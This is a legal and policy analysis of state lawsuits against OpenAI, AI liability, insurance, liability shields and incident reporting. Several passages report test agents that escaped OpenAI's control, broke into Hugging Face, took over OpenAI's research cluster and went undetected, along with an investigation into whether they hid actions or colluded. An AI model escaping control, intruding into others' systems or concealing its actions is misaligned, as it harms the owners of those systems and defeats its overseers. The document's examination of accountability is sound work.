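California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that is harmful to health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time, even if it doesn't affect them all equally. Courts have added that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable, meaning that its harm must outweigh the social value of the conduct. The state must also show that the defendant created or helped create the problem.

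The traditional examples are a blocked highway and a polluted river. Nobody owns the right to use the highway, so the state sues on everyone's behalf. It can do so before there is a crash. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an older edition of the influential summary of American law, a court can grant an injunction when harm is only threatened, but a claim for damages requires harm that has already happened.

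In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld an order to close a chemical waste site above an abandoned coal mine. Experts had testified that the ground could sink and release the chemicals, or even cause an explosion, but none of this had happened yet. In a separate opinion, one judge wrote that the more severe a possible harm is, the less likely it needs to be before a court steps in. California courts do not have to follow that opinion, but its reasoning suits catastrophic risk, where the only concern may be a small chance of a very large loss.

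California also has evidence that the threat is real, so it would not have to rely on forecasts alone. Bonta can point to agents that escaped and entered an AI platform, and argue that next time they could enter a hospital or a power company. The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state seek an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in a prohibited practice.

The state will have more trouble identifying the public right. Hugging Face's servers are private property, and so are most of the other computers at risk. OpenAI can argue that each break-in violates one owner's rights, and that many private wrongs don't add up to a public one. Bonta's answer appears to be that nearly everyone relies on connected computers. The complaint says that governments, businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments, and that any product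 that needs a computer or an internet connection could be at risk.

### Lead paint and opioids

Two earlier cases support different answers to this question. In the first, ten California cities and counties sued companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors in the first half of the twentieth century while knowing that lead poisoned children. The companies argued that the inside of a private house could not involve a public right. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court disagreed and treated housing as an essential community resource, like water or electricity. It also held the companies responsible for helping create the hazard, even though they no longer controlled the paint.

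The trial judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion into a fund for inspecting homes and removing the danger. The appeals court limited the order to homes built before 1951, and the parties settled in 2019 for $305 million.

Oklahoma's courts took a much narrower view. In 2019 a trial judge found that Johnson & Johnson's misleading marketing of opioid painkillers had helped cause an epidemic of addiction, and ordered the company to pay $465 million toward a year of treatment and prevention. The state's supreme court reversed that judgment in 2021, in *State ex rel. Hunter v. Johnson & Johnson*. It gave three main reasons:

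- The harm came from a lawful product and violated private rights, not a right shared by the public.
- The company did not control the drugs after it sold them.
- A manufacturer could face liability forever for products it had sold long ago.

The court said that nuisance law had dealt with "discrete, localized problems, not policy problems".

| | Lead paint, California | Opioids, Oklahoma | OpenAI, California |
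|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the danger | Paint already on walls | Drugs already sold | Tests the company runs itself |
| Defendant's control when the state or cities sued | None | None | Full control of future tests |
| Alleged deception | Promoted paint as suitable for homes | Understated the risk of addiction | Overstated its oversight of tests |
| Main purpose of the remedy | Pay for cleaning up homes | Pay for treatment and prevention | Change how the company tests models |
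| Outcome | $305 million settlement | Reversed on appeal | Pending |

The OpenAI case resembles the lead-paint case in what the company allegedly knew and what it told the public. The argument about public rights is also similar, because if a home can be a community resource, the networks that banks and hospitals depend on probably can be too. But lead paint was in identifiable houses, and a court could order its removal. OpenAI's tests leave nothing comparable to clean up, so abatement would have to mean better tests in the future.

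Like the problem in the Oklahoma case, containing AI agents is a policy problem that is not confined to any locality. A judge who shared the Oklahoma court's view might leave it to the legislature. But that court's objections about control and endless liability have little force here, because OpenAI had not sold the research model, chose the conditions of the test, and can change them at any time. In this respect California's claim is closer than either earlier case to a traditional nuisance, such as a factory that keeps letting fumes escape.

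Oklahoma's decision does not bind California, where courts have been more receptive to nuisance claims but still require proof. In 2021 a California trial judge rejected an opioid claim against several drug companies because the local governments had not shown that false marketing led to improper prescriptions. A year later, a federal judge applying California law held the pharmacy chain Walgreens liable for its part in San Francisco's opioid crisis. Given these rulings, Bonta's theory will probably survive an early motion to dismiss, and the harder dispute will be over whether OpenAI's current tests still put the public at substantial risk.

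### Florida's suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026, several weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) concerns harm to ChatGPT users and harm that users do to others. It alleges that the chatbot has encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters, given unreliable advice and collected children's data without parental consent.

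Four of the ten counts fall under the state's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others are negligence, gross negligence, two counts of strict product liability (defective design and failure to warn), fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. One of the trade-practice counts relies on alleged violations of a federal children's privacy law, much as California's unlawful branch can rely on other statutes. Florida states that it is bringing no federal claims, which makes it harder for OpenAI to move the case to federal court.

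Florida can bring a product liability claim because OpenAI distributes ChatGPT to the public. Such a claim would fit California's case poorly, since most of the agents in that case ran on a model that nobody outside OpenAI could use. Florida still has to persuade the court that ChatGPT is a product. It also argues that ChatGPT is less safe than ordinary consumers expect, that its dangers outweigh its benefits, and that OpenAI could have adopted a safer design. As evidence of the dangers, Florida cites the defendants' own warnings that AI could lead to human extinction. Those warnings may impress a jury, but they are about future AI, so they are weak evidence that today's chatbot has a defective design.

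Florida's case against Altman relies on a general rule that a company officer who personally takes part in a wrong can be liable for it along with the company. Nine of the ten counts name him, all except the fraud count. Florida alleges that he chose which ChatGPT features went into production and pushed out one model without enough safety review. It will have to prove that he made those decisions, because being chief executive is not enough to make him liable. California's complaint names no executive, but it includes 100 unnamed defendants, a common practice in that state that lets a plaintiff add people later.

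Personal liability could deter an executive more than a penalty borne by the company's shareholders. Florida's trade-practices law allows penalties of up to $10,000 for each willful violation, four times California's maximum. A violation also counts as willful if the defendant should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. Florida is also seeking punitive damages. But OpenAI or its insurers might cover much of the cost, so Altman might pay little even if the state won.

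Florida's nuisance claim looks weaker than California's. The people it describes mostly suffered separate injuries after using a widely available product or meeting someone who had used it, which is close to the pattern that Oklahoma's supreme court rejected. Florida also asks for money to cover what these injuries cost the state. It helps Florida that OpenAI still runs ChatGPT on its own servers and can change it at any time, whereas a drug company cannot change a pill it has already sold. OpenAI responded that it keeps training ChatGPT to recognize distress and guide users to professional help, according to NBC Palm Springs (2026).

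Other states soon adopted much of the same approach. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, relying mainly on their consumer fraud laws. Bernard and Hendrix found that these states had the same lawyers and that their complaints shared long identical passages, although each state filed in its own courts. Texas sued both OpenAI and Altman under consumer protection law later that month, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

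Iowa was the only state in the October group to add a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. According to Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), the BBC described California's suit as apparently the first by a state over the Hugging Face incident, though it is more accurately the first that is mainly about the incident. By early December, no other state was publicly known to have followed with a new suit over the intrusion.

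### Rules made one case at a time

The great advantage of general laws is that states can use them immediately. Bonta filed suit four months after the intrusion, while an ordinary amendment to SB 53 could not take effect before 2028. General laws are also hard to evade because they are broad. A developer can limit its duties under SB 53 by training a model with just under 10^26 operations or by promising little in its safety framework, but neither would protect it from a claim that its tests were unfair or a nuisance.

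Even a suit that is filed quickly can take years to resolve. The lead-paint case lasted from 2000 to 2019. AI companies may release several generations of models before an appeals court decides whether OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 were lawful. A judge can issue a preliminary injunction in the meantime, but would have to decide on incomplete evidence how a laboratory should test models that few outsiders understand.

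Many such cases end in settlements, which can come sooner than a judgment and produce large sums even when the legal theory is uncertain. The Iowa Attorney General reports more than $365 million for that state from opioid settlements, although Oklahoma's highest court rejected the nuisance theory behind Oklahoma's own opioid case. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, compared the October suits to the states' coordinated opioid litigation. But a settlement sets no precedent, and its terms do not bind other developers, who can only use them to guess what a state might demand.

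The way states pay for these cases may also affect which ones they bring. Steven Blankinship, Iowa's chief deputy attorney general, recommended hiring a private law firm for the OpenAI investigation on a contingency fee, under which the firm normally earns a share of any money it recovers. This arrangement lets a small office bring a case against a very large company. It works best when there are many victims and a large sum to collect, and worst for a near miss, where the most useful result is an order to test more carefully. California's complaint, by contrast, lists only the state's own lawyers.

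These suits also raise a problem of fair warning, because a company can check whether its model exceeds a computing threshold but can't know in advance how much monitoring a judge will consider fair. Negligence law has always involved this uncertainty, and companies manage it by watching how courts rule in other companies' cases. With ten or more states suing OpenAI in separate courts, though, the company could receive inconsistent orders about a single product.

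California has more specific rules only for OpenAI. When Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee to review the safety of each model, according to a Politico report summarized in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). A settlement of the new suit could add to those commitments. OpenAI could hardly object in principle to a term requiring it to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation, because it has already asked California to require this. The settlement would not bind Anthropic, Google or Meta.

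## Harm larger than the developer can pay for

A court can order a developer to pay for all the harm its model causes, but the victims cannot collect more than the developer has. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay the damages a court would award. The largest AI companies can afford almost any ordinary lawsuit, so only a disaster large enough to bankrupt them would make them judgment-proof.

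Suppose a company has $50 billion to lose, and releasing its new model carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is 0.01 × $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, which is 5% of the expected harm.

This changes which precautions are worth buying for the company. If $1 billion of extra safety work would halve the risk, it would spare the public $5 billion in expected harm but save the company only $0.25 billion in expected liability. A company that cared only about money would skip it. Strict liability would not help, because it increases what the company owes but not what it can pay. The company also gains nothing by making the disaster smaller, unless it can bring the harm below $50 billion. Weil's example in Noema is a system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt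 its developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy.

Real developers may have more than $50 billion. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to sell shares to the public in October. With that much to lose, the company in the example would face about 13% of the expected harm. But Anthropic has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing power, and in a bankruptcy its suppliers would compete with victims for the same money. Victims might receive part of the business, though it would be worth much less after its model had caused a catastrophe.

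Expected liability for human extinction is zero, however rich the developer is, because no court would remain to award damages. Anthropic warns investors in its S-1 filing of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Executives have a personal reason to avoid a disaster that would kill them too, but that reason is weak if they underestimate the danger or think a rival will take the same risk anyway.

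### Punitive damages for a near miss

Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large to compensate. Weil proposes making the developer pay earlier, when a smaller, related accident comes to court. The victim would receive ordinary compensation, and the court would add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe the developer had risked.

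Suppose the release in the example also carries a 50% chance of a smaller accident first, in which an escaped agent does $500 million in damage to a hospital chain. Ordinary liability already accounts for $0.5 billion of the $10 billion in expected catastrophic harm. To cover the remaining $9.5 billion, punitive damages for the smaller accident would have to be $9.5 billion ÷ 0.5, or $19 billion, because that accident has only a 50% chance of happening. The company could pay that amount, so before the release it would expect to pay for all the harm it was risking, and the $1 billion of safety work would be well worth the cost.

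But $19 billion is 38 times the hospital chain's loss, and the US Supreme Court has held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process limits punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), it told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar misconduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), it added that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional, and that when the compensation is large, punitive damages may be limited to an equal amount.

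| Punitive damages allowed | Award on top of $500 million | Expected liability for the catastrophe | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $0.5 billion | 5% |
| Equal to compensation | $0.5 billion | $0.75 billion | 7.5% |
| Nine times compensation | $4.5 billion | $2.75 billion | 27.5% |
| Weil's full amount | $19 billion | $10 billion | 100% |

A $19 billion award would very probably fail in court. Weil's best precedent is *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages of more than 500 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim millions. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court said that only potential harm to the plaintiff counts, and that juries may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case. Almost all of the $1 trillion would have fallen on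 people other than the hospital chain. The comparison with civil penalties also weakens Weil's case in California, where SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation.

State law is another obstacle. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, but Weil's formula depends on the size of the risk and would have to cover developers that were merely careless. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) warns that changing this requirement would affect all of tort law. A legislature could instead create a fine for near misses, payable to the state. The rules on punitive damages would not apply, though the Constitution also forbids fines grossly out of proportion to the offense.

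Even without constitutional limits, someone would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that did not happen. If the jury in the hospital case put the risk at 0.1% instead of 1%, the award would fall from $19 billion to $1.9 billion. *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* asks researchers to lay the groundwork for such calculations. Until they do, the awards would probably be a noisy signal of what developers should do differently, as *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* argues.

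The proposal also depends on smaller warning incidents being fairly likely. If the chance of one were 10%, the punitive damages would have to be $95 billion, which the company could not pay. In this example, the method works fully only if that chance is at least about 19%. A model that behaved well until nobody could stop it would cause no warning incidents. Weil concedes in an article for LawAI, a legal research institute, that liability handles uninsurable risks badly when such incidents are unlikely.

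Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil would therefore base the size of the award on how much preventing the small accidents also reduces the catastrophic risk. If work that cuts small break-ins by 10% also cuts the catastrophic risk by 9%, a break-in should lead to a large award, but if it cuts that risk by only 1%, the award should be small. This is a good answer in principle, but it requires the jury to estimate another number that nobody knows.

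### What insurers will cover

Weil's framework would also require developers to carry insurance, in amounts that rise as models gain dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. A developer would have to buy a policy before releasing a model, so it would pay for part of the risk up front. Insurers might also make developers safer, according to a second article from LawAI, because they can win customers by lowering premiums and, once they have sold a policy, they profit from every accident they prevent. Car insurers, for example, offer safety training and monitor how people drive.

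Insurers are best at pricing losses that are frequent, similar and independent. A car insurer with a million customers can use last year's claims to predict next year's, and one driver's crash rarely causes another's. Errors by customer-service chatbots may eventually become this predictable, but AI catastrophes will not, because there is no record of past losses, models change every few months, and one flaw in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of policyholders on the same day.

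Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophic incident could cause losses beyond insurers' capacity or expertise, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that insurance did not fully cover even the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. That settlement was 0.15% of the $1 trillion in the example.

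Many insurers are trying to cover less AI risk, even for ordinary businesses. AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American have asked state regulators for permission to limit their liability for claims involving AI, according to S&P Global. Berkley's proposed exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, including in products that merely contain it. According to *The coverage gap*, AIG said it wanted only the option to use its exclusions and had no immediate plans to do so.

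In January 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms much of the American insurance industry uses, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Verisk defines generative AI as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. An insurer would probably argue that this definition includes an agent that writes its own commands to break into a computer. The law firm Fenwick says the exclusions remove coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury from a company's general liability policy. Jones Day (2026) expects widespread adoption but notes that cyber or property policies may still cover some losses, such as those from business interruption.

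By July 2026 insurers were filing more of the exclusions with regulators, but the number of policies containing them would become clear only as customers renewed, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). A business that loses coverage may ask its AI supplier to bear the risk instead. Sellers reports that Anthropic's filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Paying out on these promises would use up money that catastrophe victims might need.

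Other companies want to sell AI insurance. Testudo, a startup, told S&P Global that it wanted to begin underwriting AI risk early because the technology would affect every kind of insurance. In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London began selling a policy, developed with the startup Armilla, for losses caused by underperforming AI tools. These products mainly cover everyday business failures. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) proposes four government interventions to build a larger market.

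### Whether to make insurance compulsory

If the law made the company in the example buy $20 billion of coverage, the company and its insurers could pay $70 billion between them, and expected liability would rise from 5% to 7% of the expected harm. At a 1% risk, a fair premium for the release would be $200 million. Halving the risk would save $100 million in premiums and $250 million in the company's own expected liability. That is $350 million in total, still far less than the $1 billion cost of the safety work. Premiums alone would therefore change little, so the case for compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers would inspect developers and insist on better safeguards.

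Insurers in other industries have a mixed record of reducing harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects examples of insurers that audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for research. In other cases, insurers underpriced policies to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Insurance can also make a company less careful, since someone else will pay for its mistakes. It reduces harm only if the insurer's supervision more than offsets this loss of care.

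Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, concludes that a badly designed insurance mandate could do little good. Trout recommends a mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and requires a lot of coverage from a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its policyholders own. In a mutual, each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to demand that they take care. Trout would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure, because a developer that uses one is still insuring itself with its own money.

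The main objection to mandatory insurance is that nobody can price the risk accurately. If the premium is too low, the insurer could fail just when victims need it. If no insurer will sell a policy at all, the mandate becomes a ban on releasing models. Some people would welcome a ban on any model too dangerous to insure, but a legislature should make that decision openly and not leave it to insurers.

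### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear reactors without protection from the cost of an accident, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 divided the cost. In its current form, the money comes from three places:

- **Private insurance.** The operator of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of coverage.
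- **The industry.** If claims exceed that amount, every operator in the country contributes up to about $166 million for each of its reactors, in yearly installments. With about 95 reactors, this brings the total to around $16 billion.
- **Congress.** Operators owe nothing beyond that total. Congress has promised to take whatever action it decides is necessary to compensate victims, but has not set money aside.

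After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million. Operators have never had to make the industry-wide contribution, so the largest part of the scheme remains untested.

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, proposes a version for AI. A frontier developer would be strictly liable for a defined class of catastrophes, up to a cap. Nobody else, including its suppliers and customers, would be liable. Victims would not have to prove carelessness or work out whom to sue, and insurers could concentrate their money on a few policies instead of covering everyone a victim might sue.

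A liability cap lower than what the developer has to lose subsidizes risk and weakens the incentive to be careful. The company in the example has $50 billion to lose. With a $16 billion cap, it would face at most $0.16 billion in expected liability, or 1.6% of the expected harm, compared with 5% under ordinary law. Trout argues that a cap need not make developers less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what they pay, but for this company that is true only if the cap is at least $50 billion.

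The industry-wide contribution has a better effect because it makes each operator pay for the others' accidents. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies founded an institute that inspects plants and shares safety lessons among them. Frontier developers could do the same, but there are far fewer of them than reactors. Raising $50 billion from five developers would take $10 billion from each, including the one that had just caused the disaster.

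### Payment before and after a catastrophe

Under Price-Anderson, nuclear operators pay nothing for the risk of harm above the liability cap. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* suggests that the government insure the equivalent risk from AI and charge developers according to how dangerous their models are. It argues that this would lead to less litigation than Weil's punitive damages and make it clearer to developers what to fix, if the government could price the risk accurately.

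| Remedy | Before a catastrophe | After a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Only the threat of a lawsuit | Pays up to the developer's assets |
| Weil's punitive damages | Charge the developer if a smaller accident leads to a successful lawsuit | Add nothing |
| Compulsory insurance | Premiums and the insurer's safety conditions | Pays up to the policy limit |
| Nuclear-style scheme | Premiums and inspections by insurers or other developers | Pays up to the cap, mostly from the industry |
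| Government insurance | A fee based on risk | Pays from public funds |

Only the measures in the middle column can influence a developer risking human extinction. A government could not compensate anyone after such a disaster, but it could charge a developer $10 billion today for a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Because the government collects the fee beforehand, no court or insurer has to survive the disaster. But an official would have to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, and the developer would hire experts to argue for the lower number.

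### The safe harbor in SB 813

Liability shields instead reduce what a developer owes. SB 813, which became California's voluntary scheme for AI auditors, began in March 2025 as a plan to grant immunity in exchange for private certification. Under that plan, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product then injured someone or damaged property, the certification would have given its developer, or a business that used it, a complete defense unless the defendant had acted intentionally.

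Fathom, the group that sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of the certifiers. A group of academics and other experts supported the bill, writing that AI changes too fast for traditional agencies and that independent specialists could keep safety standards up to date while remaining accountable to the government. Immunity would have given developers a reason to submit to those standards voluntarily.

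Critics replied that it would remove the main reason to be careful. The committee's analysis describes a hypothetical company that puts self-driving cars on the road despite noticing serious safety problems. If the software was certified and a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. Such a company would also have a reason not to look for dangers, so that nobody could accuse it of causing harm intentionally. Certifiers competing for customers might lower their standards. The Consumer Attorneys of California, whose members represent injured people, added that courts can already take a company's compliance with good standards into account.

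The committee approved the bill by 10 votes to 0 on April 29, 2025, after its author agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could overcome this presumption with contrary evidence, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The change removed most of the developer's protection, since negligence plaintiffs must prove carelessness anyway and a presumption of care does not help against a strict liability claim.

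The Senate's analysis of the January 2026 version no longer lists the presumption among the bill's provisions. The version Newsom signed in September 2026 treats an audit only as relevant evidence, which is close to what the Consumer Attorneys had said courts could already do.

### The Illinois proposal

The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have shielded developers from liability only for the largest disasters. It defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would not be liable if it had not caused the harm intentionally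 or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before the release, and had published a transparency report. It could also qualify for this protection by accepting the EU's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models.

The 100-person threshold would have let a developer owe less for a worse disaster. If a terrorist used its model to make a pathogen that injured nobody else, the victims' families could sue the developer for negligence if 99 people died, but not if 100 did. The conditions were also easy to meet, because the protocol had to describe tests and safeguards but did not have to be adequate. Read literally, the bill would have protected a developer that followed its protocol only until it released the model.

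OpenAI backed the bill, according to *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (Tolomia, 2026). The best argument for the bill is that one lawsuit could ruin a developer that had followed a sensible plan, and fear of this could keep useful models off the market. The shield would also have rewarded developers for publishing safety documents, which Illinois did not yet require. But a developer can already expect to avoid most of the cost of a catastrophe by going bankrupt. In the $1 trillion example, the bill would have cut expected liability from 5% of the harm to nothing, unless the victims could prove intent or recklessness.

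Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project said there was no reason to reduce AI companies' liability, according to Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026). Wisor cited the group's poll, in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting the companies from liability. The poll is weak evidence about this bill, because an exemption with conditions might have polled better. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill set a "very low" bar and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which would have made developers liable when their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

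SB 3444 has not reached a vote. The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then sent the bill back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, 2026 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027 unless lawmakers revive it first.

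## How regulators learn of failures

Fines, lawsuits and insurance premiums affect a developer only if someone outside the company finds out what its models did. The developer usually knows first, because it runs the computers, keeps the logs and employs the people who can interpret them, but it also has reasons not to disclose what it knows.

The public cannot request incident reports, but someone who sues a developer can still ask a judge to order the company to hand over its copy for use as evidence. Public disclosures can also become evidence. In California's complaint, Attorney General Rob Bonta uses OpenAI's publications against it. According to Boone, they include a November research report in which the company found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

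Reporting an incident can also hurt a company's reputation and lead to new rules. Less than three weeks after OpenAI's July 21 announcement, California legislators questioned state officials about the intrusion at a public hearing. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is mostly voluntary, companies that offer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. A maximum penalty of $1 million for hiding an incident does little to offset these risks of reporting.

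A company that stays silent also takes a risk if a victim may speak first, as Hugging Face did. The temptation to say nothing is greatest when nobody outside the company could notice the failure, as when the agents took over OpenAI's own research cluster.

### Undetected, unreported or barely described

A regulator can miss a failure because the developer never detected it, detected it but did not report it, or reported it in too little detail for the regulator to act on. Reporting deadlines address only the second problem, because a developer can't report a failure it hasn't noticed and can meet a deadline with a vague report.

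The Hugging Face intrusion was mainly a failure of detection. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring did not alert the researchers running the test. On July 17, the day after Hugging Face announced the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. It did not connect the attack to its own agents until July 20, after an internal alert. Even a one-hour reporting deadline would not have produced a report about Hugging Face before then.

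The California Attorney General gives a harsher version, alleging that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. The two versions are compatible if Hugging Face's announcement revealed the attack and OpenAI's alert helped identify the attacker. In both versions, the victim detected the attack before the company that caused it did. OpenAI has acknowledged that "some early signals" could have led to an earlier response, and says it now monitors agents' reasoning, tool use and actions more closely.

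The other two problems, missing reports and gaps in what must be reported, are harder to see from outside. OpenAI filed no formal EU report on the RubyGems incident, although the AI Office already knew about it. Under SB 53, developers normally don't have to report a loss of control that injures nobody, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report any of the more than 80 losses of control it admitted to Bonta's office.

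The figure also shows how little a bare report can convey, because it leaves out how many of the agents reached the internet, whose systems they entered and how long OpenAI took to notice.

### The dispute over California's subpoenas

A subpoena is a demand for documents or testimony that a court can enforce. Bonta served one on OpenAI as part of a wider investigation of the cybersecurity risks from its models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. The complaint refers to more than one subpoena.

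Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages it had sent to outsiders. The messages allegedly described only selected incidents, and only in general terms. Bonta also accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the company had engaged "constructively" with the attorney general's office to share information and would continue to do so. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published, but did not mention the subpoenas in the quoted statement.

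Outsiders cannot judge the dispute without seeing what the state asked for and what OpenAI handed over. Companies often object to broad subpoenas or answer them in stages, and some redactions may protect details that would help hackers. But OpenAI counted more than 80 losses of control, so it presumably has some record of each one, and Bonta says the state did not get those records.

The lawsuit gives the state more ways to obtain them. The state can question OpenAI's employees under oath, and a judge can penalize the company for withholding evidence. This could take many months, though, and OpenAI may have replaced the models by then.

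Evidence can also disappear, as when OpenAI erased the agents' messages in July. In August, 15 other states demanded that OpenAI preserve all potentially relevant records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The states' letter cannot recover the erased messages or give employees new legal protection, but it would make any later destruction of records much harder to excuse.

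### What the outside investigators could examine

OpenAI also invited in outside researchers. In July, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, posted 13 points for OpenAI to address, including whether its models had colluded (Fortune, 2026). By the end of the month, Greenblatt and two METR researchers were at OpenAI's offices looking for answers.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) addresses seven questions agreed with OpenAI: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question. The three investigators spent six days at the company over three visits. They reviewed records from about 1,300 agents and questioned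 OpenAI's researchers, but could not run the main model involved.

The agreed period was June 26 to July 13, but almost everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The exclusions covered much of what a regulator would want to know.

| Left out | What a regulator could have learned |
|---|---|
| Events before June 26, including the warning signs in May | Whether OpenAI could have prevented the attack |
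| Events after July 13, including the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster | How far the agents got inside the company |
| How well the safeguards worked and how extensive the security breach was | Whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care |
| OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes | Whether the attack could happen again |
| Other similar incidents, and how training had produced the behavior | Whether this was an isolated failure |

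OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. In return, the investigators could state whether they thought anything important was missing. They reported that, apart from the redactions they had marked, nothing important to their conclusions was missing. METR took no payment, but it accepted computing credits from OpenAI, and the investigators used about $400,000 worth.

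Wijk and colleagues also knew that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and they acknowledge that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator who needs the company's permission to return is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but hardly discussed OpenAI's organizational failures. The criticism is fair, though those failures were outside the investigators' scope. Their work still revealed things OpenAI had not. Forlini notes that OpenAI's own report omitted the instructions it gave the agents. The outside report describes those instructions in general terms and says they made clear that agents could solve each task only in the intended way.

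According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation would also trace the misbehavior to its causes in training and check whether the planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months.

### What each authority can demand

| Authority | What developers must send it | What else it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Incident reports and internal-use summaries | SB 53 gives it no express power to demand more |
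| New York's new office | Incident reports, internal-use summaries and ownership statements | More information, if it writes rules requiring it |
| A state attorney general | Usually little | Documents and testimony, by subpoena |
| The EU AI Office | Serious incident reports and, from companies that signed the Code, safety frameworks and model reports | Documents, answers and access to the model itself |

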